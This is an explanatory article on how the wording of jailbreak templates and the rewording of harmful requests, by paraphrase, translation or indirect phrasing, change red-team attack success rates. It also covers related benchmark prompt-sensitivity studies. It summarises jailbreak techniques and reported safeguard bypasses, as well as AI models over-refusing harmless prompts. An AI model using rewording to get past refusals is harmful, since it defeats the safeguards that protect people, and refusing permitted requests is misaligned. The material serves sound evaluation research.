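# Sensitivity of Red-Team Results to the Wording of Attack Prompt Templates

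## What an attack success rate is and where wording enters it

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone else does. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, it mostly consists of sending harmful requests and checking whether the model refuses them. Developers train their models to refuse, and a text that gets round the refusal is called a jailbreak. Red teamers used to report mainly examples of failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that red teamers increasingly report an attack success rate, or ASR. This is the share of requests, or of attempts, that ended in a success for the attacker.

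The ASR depends on both the model and the wording of the prompts. The same harmful request may get a different answer when it is worded differently. Testers choose the wording, usually from very many equally suitable options. The sensitivity of red-team results to wording is how much the ASR changes when they choose another.

### One test, step by step

A test begins with a request, meaning the harmful thing asked for, regardless of how it is worded. Papers also call this a seed, base prompt, goal or behaviour. The exact text in which the request reaches the model is its surface form. A benchmark, a standard set of test items, normally has one wording for each request, its canonical form. The tester may send that wording unchanged or insert it in a template, a fixed text that can hold many different requests. The target model, meaning the model under test, produces a response, and a judge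 (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether the response counts as a success for the attacker. The tester then counts the successes.

Each of these steps involves a choice. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) document theirs in detail in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models, kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two models, and ranked these by how many models had responded safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 of the top 75 prompts in each hazard category, preferring short, direct and grammatically clear ones that would be easy to transform. This gave 264 requests across eleven categories. Wording already matters at this stage, because a long or roundabout version of an equally harmful request was less likely to be selected.

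Next the team took twelve known jailbreak attacks, some of them templates, from the literature and from practitioners. Attacks often have several settings, so the team tried a range of documented ones on about 15 other requests and three models, and kept the settings with the highest ASR. The team targeted eight models with downloadable weights, chosen mainly by download counts. Each model received the requests in their published wording and in transformed versions, always as a single message with no earlier conversation.

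A set of language models scored each response on whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gave usable help, and a fixed rule used the two scores to decide whether the response was a violation. (Judges make mistakes, and according to *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), even the wording of the judge's instructions changes the reported rate.) The team then divided the number of violating responses by the total number of responses, which gave an unsafe share of 11.08% for the plain requests and 18.65% under attack.

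So the ASR of Maple and colleagues is a share of responses. Many other papers count differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a common definition as the share of requests for which the judge marks at least one of several responses as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues call the term misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks, while most studies report a fraction of attack goals. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. Here, the one-shot rate is the ASR when each request gets one attempt and one response. The any-success rate is the share of requests that succeed at least once across several templates, surface forms or attempts. Papers also call it the union, Top-1 or best-of-K. Repeated attempts can raise the any-success rate even if the wording stays the same.

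### Three ways to change the wording

A tester can reword the request itself and leave everything else unchanged. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this with 370 requests in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. Each request had five surface forms: the canonical English text, a paraphrase made by machine-translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. They prepared all the texts in advance so every model received the same ones.

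Rewording a request risks changing what it asks for. Intent preservation means that the reworded request still asks for the same harmful thing. A judge model in the same study found the intent preserved in 94.1% of the mixed-language versions but only 82.4% of the indirect questions, some of which had softened into abstract inquiries. A harmless answer to a softened question is poor evidence of how the model would respond to the original.

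A tester can also keep the request word for word and change the text around it, such as a sentence of the template or a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. The line between this and rewording the request is not sharp, because an appeal to urgency can stand beside the request or form part of it. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026) covers several such borderline cases, using AI agents that operate software tools and six forms of request, including neutral, honorific, indirect and urgent ones. For one small model, Qwen3-8B, a test with only the neutral form would have found no safety violations, while each of the other five forms produced some.

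Finally, the tester can switch to another template, often one that works by a different mechanism. Results can differ widely between templates. In the MLCommons results, the average unsafe rate was 35.7% for role-play and template attacks, and between 12.0% and 14.9% for several categories of attack that disguise the text, perturb it or try to override the model's instructions directly.

Switching templates and rewording a template should be treated separately because they raise different concerns. A different template is in effect a different attack, so a different success rate is unsurprising. If the rate jumps after someone swaps a few synonyms, the problem is more serious, because the original figure measured the success of one exact text and was weak evidence about the attack in general.

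### Four requests in three templates

An attack success rate depends heavily on how results are counted. In an invented example, a tester inserts four requests into each of three templates and gets one response to each of the twelve combinations.

| | Template A | Template B | Template C | Any template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | success | refusal | success | success |
| Request 2 | refusal | success | refusal | success |
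| Request 3 | refusal | refusal | success | success |
| Request 4 | refusal | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| Success rate | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The three templates have success rates of 25%, 25% and 50%. Their average is 33%, or four successes in twelve attempts, and the any-success rate is 75%. All of these figures are correct, but each describes a different attacker. An attacker who knows only template A gets 25% of the requests through. One who picks a template at random each time can expect 33%. One who knows C is the best and always uses it gets 50%, and one who tries all three on every request gets 75%.

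Templates A and B have the same rate but succeed on different requests. This is an interaction, a part of the result that depends on a particular pairing, such as a template with a request or a model. Template variance measures how much the ASR, averaged over requests, differs between templates, which here have rates of 25%, 25% and 50%. Interactions can be present even when template variance is zero. If template C had failed on request 1, all three templates would have had a rate of 25%, and the any-success rate would still have been 75%. Each template alone would have missed two of the three requests that could succeed, but a tester who looked only at the rates would have concluded that the choice of template hardly mattered.

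Educational testing has long had the same problem, since a pupil's mark depends on the examiner and the questions as well as on the pupil. Generalizability theory, a statistical method developed around this problem, splits the variation in scores by source and then predicts the error of other test designs, such as one with twice as many examiners. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the method for ratings by language models, describes it as a way to estimate how far a score would carry over to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. Alternative wordings are one such set of conditions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly splits the variation among test items, prompt variants and repeated runs. It recommends a small pilot study to find the main sources of variation,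 but warns that the advice depends on which prompts the pilot includes.

### Estimate and estimand

Statisticians distinguish an estimate, the number a study produces, from the estimand, the quantity that number is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research explain the difference with a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the old one, the researchers use those figures to draw conclusions about future patients as well as those in the trial. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other would be invalid at any sample size, because the two estimands differ.

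For red teaming they propose to fix the estimand with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- a success criterion *s*, which says for any request and response whether the response is the undesirable behaviour in question;
- a distribution *D* over requests, which says which requests count and how often each occurs;
- conditions *C*, which cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information and the method of attack.

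The criterion *s* is an ideal. In practice the judge stands in for it, as the list of test requests stands in for *D*. The estimand is then the probability that a request drawn from *D*, in an attack under *C*, leads to a response that meets *s*. Its exact form also depends on how the tester combines several attempts at one request. Write P for the request, τ for a template, τ(P) for the request inside that template and L for the target model, so that L(τ(P)) is the response. The figures from the grid then correspond to these quantities:

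| Figure in the grid | Estimand |
|---|---|
| 25%, template A alone | Pr[s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1] with τ = A |
| 33%, average | mean over τ of Pr[s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1] |
| 50%, best single template | maximum over τ of Pr[s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1] |
| 75%, any-success rate | Pr[maximum over τ of s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1] |

The last two rows differ only in where the maximum is taken. Taking it outside the probability selects one template for all requests, while taking it inside allows each request to be paired with a template that works on it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers call both quantities Top-1.

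Wording enters this definition in two places. The distribution *D* ranges over written prompts, so it mixes what people ask for with how they phrase it, and templates are part of the conditions *C*. A report can describe its requests, judge and target model carefully and still omit how often each wording is supposed to occur, which leaves the estimand of its average undefined. The grid's 33% average gives each template equal weight. If attackers used C half the time and A and B a quarter each, the average would be 37.5%. If nine in ten used A and the rest C, it would be 27.5%. The same twelve outcomes support any average from 25% to 50%, depending on how the templates are weighted. The any-success rate also depends on which templates are included, since it is 50% for A and B together and 75% when C is added.

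*Measured or Real?* (2026) gives a complete definition of the target for ordinary benchmarks, which is the average score over a defined population of prompts that differ in how they phrase the instructions and arrange the possible answers. Red-team studies seldom have such a population. Zhou and colleagues say that their five surface forms are not a sample from a defined population, and they present their results as a description of those five. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that an ASR may reflect one configuration of an attack rather than the wider range. They also withhold their templates, to avoid helping attackers and to keep developers from tuning models to the test. That is a good reason to withhold the texts, but testers can still explain how they chose them, as Maple and colleagues do.

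When red teaming aims only to show that a failure exists, one success is enough. The estimand starts to matter when someone compares results.

### What people use the rates for

Governments and companies often make such comparisons. In September 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced results from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under "a common jailbreaking technique", compared with 8% for US reference models. The announcement concluded that DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible to jailbreaking. A gap that wide would probably remain even if the prompts were substantially reworded. But it was measured with one technique, so the conclusion about jailbreaking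 in general assumes that the technique is typical.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured a different kind of success rate for another Chinese model. For each model tested, CAISI selected the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks on 30 requests related to offensive hacking. This corresponds to the 50% in the grid, the rate for the best single template. Based on this and other tests, CAISI described GLM-5.2 as potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models. Its rate should not be put on the same trend line as the 94%, because the 94% comes from a common technique rather than the most effective of 30. Results from different versions of the MLCommons benchmark are also hard to compare. Attacks raised the unsafe share by 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and by 7.57 in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress in safety,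 because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

Claims that a fix worked are based on similar numbers. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. The announcement gives no rate for other wordings of that technique.

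## Prompt sensitivity on ordinary benchmarks

Researchers have also studied how prompt wording affects scores on ordinary benchmarks, which test abilities such as reasoning, factual knowledge and programming. The items have known answers, so a tester can change the wording and score the responses against the same answer key. Early studies found very large changes in scores. Later work disputed how much of the change came from the models and how much from the scoring.

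### Punctuation, spacing and capitals

The format of a benchmark question includes labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after them, the line breaks, and the letters or numbers that mark the options. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much these details affect accuracy, using a tool called FormatSpread that generates alternative formats and searches for the best and worst of them.

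The alternatives come from a grammar, a set of rules for building formats out of parts. A field consists of a label, a separator and a slot for the text, and a format joins several fields. The rules can change separators, spacing, capitals and the numbering style of the options, but not the words of the labels, so "Passage:" is equivalent to "PASSAGE:" but not to "Text:". Further restrictions exclude layouts that nobody would naturally write. If the options change from letters to Roman numerals, the instructions change to match.

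For a set of equivalent formats p₁ to pₙ, the spread is the difference between the highest and the lowest accuracy:

spread = max accuracy(pᵢ) − min accuracy(pᵢ)

A model that scores 80% in its best format and 65% in its worst has a spread of 15 accuracy points. Because spread is a range, testing more formats can widen it but not narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would increase the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks.

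Testing 320 formats on each of 1,000 items would take 320,000 responses for a single task. To reduce that number, FormatSpread treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of many slot machines without wasting money on bad ones. It keeps a probability distribution for the accuracy of each format. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that format's distribution. This method, called Thompson sampling, uses most of the responses on promising formats but still tests some whose accuracy is uncertain. FormatSpread uses half its responses to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 51,200 responses, it came within one accuracy point of the true spread, compared with four points when the responses were divided equally among the formats.

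The team used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five solved examples in each prompt. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread across the models was 7.5 points, and LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, had a spread of 76 points on one task. The team then ran the larger search, with 320 formats, on two stronger models. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, had a median spread of 6.4 points, but a quarter of the tasks had a spread of 14.8 or more, and the maximum was 56.2. For LLaMA-2-70B, the median was 17.1 and the maximum 87.6.

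For comparing models, a more important result was that a format's effect on one model correlated only weakly with its effect on another. Sclar and colleagues checked whether the worse of two formats on one model was also the worse on a second. This held for 57% of pairs between LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, and for 61% between Falcon-7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions, where chance would give 50%. So there was no format that a benchmark could adopt as good for all models, and using the same one for all of them could favour one model by accident. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% probability that the other led by at least two points in a different format. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

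### Reworded instructions

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of the instructions, which FormatSpread leaves unchanged. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks from two benchmarks. A person checked the paraphrases and rejected 10% on one benchmark and 16% on the other, leaving about 240 per task on the first and 175 on the second. They ran up to 16 open models on 100 items per paraphrase, or about 6.5 million instances. They also added 14 tasks with human-written paraphrases and a smaller test of four OpenAI models.

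The team used Kendall's W to measure how closely the paraphrases agreed in ranking the models. W equals 1 when all the rankings are identical and approaches 0 as they lose any common order. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. In one reasoning task, a model ranked first of eleven with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Changing a single word could have large, opposite effects on different models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

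The most striking pairs of paraphrases overstate the usual effect. A task with 240 paraphrases has 28,680 pairs, and with only 100 items per paraphrase, some odd rankings will arise by chance. W is a better guide because it uses all the paraphrases, though sampling error still lowers it.

Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that a benchmark should use many paraphrases and that the right summary depends on who needs the number. They proposed three:

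| Score | Calculation | Intended user |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | accuracy with the best paraphrase | a developer building one application, who can choose the instructions |
| Average | mean accuracy over all paraphrases | a model developer reporting general robustness |
| Combined | maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)) | someone choosing a model for many uses, with prompts that vary |

The choice of metric can change which model ranks first. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for the highest maximum, 0.74, but its average was only 0.17. The gap between them is 0.57, so its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32. A developer who can find and keep the best instruction may still prefer this model, although the maximum of many noisy scores is partly luck. Mizrahi and colleagues advise confirming the chosen instruction on new items. Computing the average takes many responses,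 but PromptEval, another method from 2024, can estimate the whole distribution of scores from a fraction of them.

Most of these models were small even for their time. In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) gave four GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models the same content as plain text or in a common format for structured text (Markdown, YAML or JSON). They compared each model's best and worst formats on each of seven benchmarks with a matched-pair t-test, which uses the difference between the two formats on each item so that variation in item difficulty cancels out. In 25 of the 28 comparisons, the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the formats were really equal, was below 0.001.

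Choosing the best and worst formats after seeing the scores makes small p-values more likely. But four formats allow only twelve ordered pairs, and multiplying those 25 p-values by twelve would still leave them below 0.012, so the differences were probably real. Again, they did not carry over between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, a GPT-3.5 model scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown. The newer of the two GPT-4 models did best with Markdown, at 81.2%, and worst with JSON, at 73.9%.

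### The scoring objection

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program does not recognise. If the program expects "B" and the model writes out the text of option B, the program may record an error. A new template that changes how the model phrases its answers will then change the score, even if the model's ability is unchanged.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the scoring method accounts for much of the reported sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates and compared conventional scoring with a judge model that checked each response against the correct answer. The conventional methods included using rules to extract answers from text and, for multiple-choice questions, comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the options.

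On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Google's Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with conventional scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. With the judge, the average correlation between the rankings of the four open models from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the conventional program could recognise equivalent expressions, rankings were already stable without a judge. The judge also reduced the standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so better models do not explain the result.

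Results in the earlier work support this objection. Sclar and colleagues mainly scored by option probabilities. When they instead required the output to begin with the exact answer, median spreads rose to between 12 and 28 points, partly because models often gave no valid answer. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when they scored by option probabilities, but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% when they scored by exact match. The wording clearly affected the model's output in this task, but which format scored higher depended on the scoring rule.

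Vague instructions can have a similar effect. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) argues that models can often do a task but fail to output the result properly because a minimal prompt does not specify its format. Fuller instructions gave higher accuracy and less variation. Mizrahi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Rankings agreed better on the reasoning benchmark, where they added an example of the expected output to every prompt, than on the simple language tasks, where they did not. The tasks and the set of models also differed, so this is only suggestive.

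However, changing a prompt's format sometimes leads a model to give answers that even a lenient grader would mark wrong. One GPT-4 model solved 76.2% of a set of programming problems with plain-text prompts and 22.0% with JSON prompts. When He and colleagues read the outputs, they found that with JSON the model usually explained its reasoning and then stopped without writing the code.

A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people mark the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the outcome was the same under every template. For the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the outcome was the same under every template for only 52% of the questions. Hua and colleagues take these results as evidence that templates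 matter little, which is reasonable for average accuracy.

### What newer models show

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open models on questions changed in ways that should not affect the right answer. Some changes altered words, for example with typos or extra spaces. Others padded the prompt with stray characters, added material such as a persona, or paraphrased the question. A judge model checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest changes and found that only five had lost essential information. The table shows how many points accuracy fell from the original questions to the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

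| Model | Altered words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These results contradict Hua and colleagues less than they seem to. Both teams used GPT-4o to write paraphrases, and both found that paraphrases hardly changed the average score for most models. GPT-5 was the exception, but it ran with minimal reasoning and scored only 74.0% on the original questions, below the much smaller Qwen3-32B, so its results are weak evidence about GPT-5 with full reasoning. Most of the large falls came from damage to the text, through altered words or stray characters, which Hua and colleagues did not test. The damage was heavy, since each word had a 50% chance of receiving typos by default. But Llama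 3.1 8B also lost 14.8 points when Romanou and colleagues only added a persona, which leaves the question intact. They suggest that paraphrases by a language model may also standardise the text and make it easier to read.

The scoring objection partly applies here too. Romanou and colleagues counted an answer only if the model put it inside a specified tag. Every version of a question included this instruction, but if a typo or stray character led a model to omit the tag, a correct answer would count as an error.

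They also report that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, including those where only two adjacent models swapped places. The correlation between the old and new rankings ranged from 0.63 for some kinds of padding to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation when the prompts contained no solved examples.

Their most quoted figure is that changes of wording account for up to half of the variance in performance. The calculation marks each answer as 1 if correct and 0 if not, and splits the variance of these marks into two parts:

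total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard, and the second when the answer to the same question is right in one wording and wrong in another. The second part made up roughly half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It is an upper bound on the effect of wording because each wording got only one response, so it also includes any random variation between runs.

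A benchmark score can be stable even when a large share of the variance is within questions. Suppose a model answers question 1 correctly only in wording A and question 2 correctly only in wording B. All of the variance is then within questions, yet accuracy is 50% in both wordings. This helps explain why *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* attributes only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU to prompts. That percentage is a share of the variance of the estimated average, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. The wordings also differed less, since they kept the task and the answer format the same.

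*CombEval* (2026) found a similar pattern in somewhat newer models. It tested models on counting problems in their original wording and in a natural-language rewrite. Average accuracy was similar for both, but DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash solved both versions of a problem noticeably less often than they solved either one. The strongest recent models were more consistent. Newer models seem much less sensitive to ordinary paraphrase than the models of 2023, although part of that apparent progress comes from better scoring. Damaged text still lowers their scores, and rewording still changes individual answers.

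### What carries over to red teaming

The weak correlation between models suggests that an attack template that works well on one model may work poorly on another. Safety rankings based on a single template are therefore open to the same doubt as accuracy rankings based on one. The effect sizes, such as the median spread of 6.4 accuracy points on classification tasks, cannot be used to estimate how much an ASR will vary, because whether a model refuses is separate from whether it knows an answer.

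The scoring objection also applies to red teaming, but the remedy is weaker there. Hua and colleagues could give their judge the right answer to compare with the response. Red teaming has no answer key, so the judge has to decide whether a response is harmful and useful enough to count as a success, and templates can change the style of responses in ways that make this harder. Rewording is also harder to check without a key. Romanou and colleagues could define a harmless change as one that leaves the right answer the same, but a red team has to check separately that a rewording preserves the intent, by comparing what the two versions ask for.

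The other big difference is who chooses the wording. Sclar and colleagues limited their grammar to formats that an ordinary user might plausibly pick, and an average over wordings is a sensible summary for such users. An attacker looks for the wording that works best and has no reason to stay within natural formats. The maximum over wordings, which Mizrahi and colleagues recommend to application developers, fits an attacker better, because developers and attackers can both search for a good template and keep using it.

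An attacker can also switch templates from one request to the next. Changes in individual answers can therefore raise the any-success rate even when they cancel out in an exam average, as happened with templates A and B in the earlier grid.

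## Rewording the request by paraphrase, translation and style

Rewording an exam question often changes individual answers but leaves the average score about the same. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in the most carefully controlled study of harmful requests, which sent 370 requests in five surface forms each. No form was the most dangerous for every model, but different requests succeeded in different forms. Studies that changed the tone of the requests or rewrote them more thoroughly have reported much larger effects, with success rates rising by more than 50 percentage points. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies changed the text by different amounts and did not all count successes the same way.

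### The same request in five forms

Zhou and colleagues took requests about physical harm, computer abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing from two public benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench. They sent all 1,850 prompts to each of five models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from Google, and DeepSeek-V3.

In earlier studies of translation and paraphrase, the target model often had to reword the request before answering it. If such an attack fails, the model may just have translated the request badly. Another chatbot can write the rewordings in advance, but it may refuse the worst requests or tone them down. Zhou and colleagues therefore used machine translation, which never refuses, to produce the paraphrases, the Chinese versions and the mixed Chinese and English versions. They used a language model only for the indirect questions, which required a new sentence structure.

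The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer, Anthropic, had no model in the test. It labelled each response for refusal and, separately, for harmful content of practical use. Its input always included the original request, so a harmless answer to a softened question did not count as a success. To check the judge, a person labelled 185 responses without seeing its labels. The two agreed on harmful content with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was higher for English responses (0.92) than for Chinese (0.82) or mixed ones (0.81), but high enough in all three that errors with foreign-language text are unlikely to explain the results. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed less closely with the first (kappa 0.67 on 250 responses), though the two marked almost the same number as harmful.

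The first judge also rated 91.9% of the paraphrases and 93.8% of the Chinese translations as preserving the request's intent, close to the figure for the mixed versions and well above the 82.4% for indirect questions. Using one judge for both tasks is a weakness, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because a judge that misinterprets a request may make the same mistake in both.

### Stable averages, different failures

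The table shows the percentage of requests that drew harmful content from each model. The first five columns are one-shot rates, and the last is the any-success rate.

| Model | Canonical | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 20.5 |
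| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 25.1 |

Zhou and colleagues compared each rewording with the canonical form on each model, for a total of 20 comparisons. They used McNemar's test to check whether the requests whose results differed between the two forms changed mostly in one direction. After a correction for the number of tests, six of the 20 differences were statistically significant. Only one of the six was an increase in unsafe results. It occurred with GPT-4o-mini, where 24 requests that were safe in English became unsafe in Chinese and two changed the other way. In the other five, the rewording reduced unsafe results.

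The tests in the remaining 14 comparisons were too weak to rule out an effect of rewording. In a typical comparison, only 26 requests changed outcome, and the test was likely to detect a difference only if about 78% of those changes went in the same direction, a net difference of about four percentage points.

The any-success rate was higher than the rate for the worst single form on every model, by between 3.3 points (GPT-4o-mini) and 12.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The sizes of these gaps are more informative than the fact that their confidence intervals all exclude zero, since an any-success rate can never be lower than the rate for one of the forms it includes. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of all requests were safe in canonical form and unsafe in at least one other.

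The Gemini 2.5 Pro results show how this can happen even when no form is especially dangerous. All four rewordings drew harmful content less often than the canonical form, three of them about half as often. Yet the rewordings drew harmful content on about 48 requests that had been safe in their canonical wording. A tester looking only at the averages would conclude that rewording made the model safer. These 48 or so cases are interactions between request and wording, like those between templates A and B in the earlier grid.

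The same model's results also depend on what counts as a success. It refused 71.4% of requests in canonical English and 58.6% in Chinese, but its Chinese responses contained harmful content about half as often. A tester who counted every non-refusal as a success would therefore call the Chinese version more dangerous. The length limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) may have contributed to the lower rate of harmful content in Chinese, because it could cut off a long answer before the harmful part.

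### Ruling out chance and changes of meaning

Some of these new failures might have come from the extra attempts rather than from the wording. To check, Zhou and colleagues sent the canonical form of every request five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. As in the main experiment, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0. Even so, 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in wording. But none of the 370 requests went from a safe response to an unsafe one on either model, whereas rewording had produced new failures on 9.2% of requests for GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

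This is strong evidence that the new failures on those two models came from the wording. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap. The result also applies only at temperature 0. Chat services normally use a higher temperature, at which repeated attempts can produce new failures even if the wording stays the same.

Their second check was a calculation. If the five forms succeeded on requests independently of one another, with one-shot rates p₁ to p₅, the any-success rate would be

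1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

If the forms succeeded independently, the rate would be 26% for GPT-4o and 58% for DeepSeek-V3, but the observed rates are 12.4% and 25.1%. Across the five models, the rates predicted under independence range from 26% to 58%, and the observed rates from 12% to 28%. The forms therefore succeed on many of the same requests, and a request that succeeds in one form is more likely than average to succeed in another.

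Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the gap does not come simply from drawing five times. The calculation supports that conclusion less strongly than the repeats do, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Random variation in responses to a single wording would therefore also produce overlapping failures and an any-success rate below the independent figure. The calculation does show that nobody can work out an any-success rate from a table of one-shot rates.

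Changes in meaning do not explain the result either. When Zhou and colleagues left out every rewording that the judge marked as having lost the intent, the any-success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did not change.

A more serious limitation is that the same translation software produced three of the four rewordings. Any quirks it has would appear in all three, making their failures overlap more than those of independent rewordings. The software does not explain all the failures, because the indirect questions, which did not go through it, led to new failures on 1.1% to 4.6% of requests for the three models with reported figures. But five forms, three of them from the same software, are a narrow sample of the ways people might phrase a request.

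The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the study gives no direct evidence about current ones. Its results differ strikingly from those reported for older models. In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that translating AdvBench requests into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's refusals about 79% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models have since become safer on translated requests, and that earlier studies overstated success by not checking whether the intent survived translation. Chinese is also one of the languages with the most training data, so a small effect in Chinese is weak evidence about languages with less.

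### Harmless requests change too

If wording affects whether a model answers or refuses borderline requests, rewording should also affect harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues tested this by applying the same process to 250 safe prompts from XSTest that superficially resemble dangerous ones. Between 6% and 18% of these prompts were answered in canonical form but refused in at least one other form. For DeepSeek-V3, 18.0% of harmless prompts changed in this way, compared with 6.2% of harmful ones that became unsafe. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 10.0% and 13.0%.

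So rewording seems to make models less predictable in both directions, rather than just weakening their safeguards. However, the two sets of prompts differ in topic, so a difference of a few points between them means little. Pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same subject would test this better.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, examined harmless requests on a larger scale. They built ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 prompts, by generating five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless prompts from three existing benchmarks. An automatic filter kept paraphrases that were close enough to the original in meaning (a similarity of at least 0.60, where 1 is identical) and different enough in spelling. A second filter used three classifiers to select prompts that looked neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe.

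For each prompt that a model refused, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that it had accepted. They calculated a confusion score from differences in the model's representation of the words, the probabilities it gave them and how predictable the whole text was to the model. They classed refusals with an average score of at least 0.75 as severe. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, two small open models, each refused 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were severe, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The older Llama 2 13B refused 62.2% of the prompts, and half of its refusals were severe.

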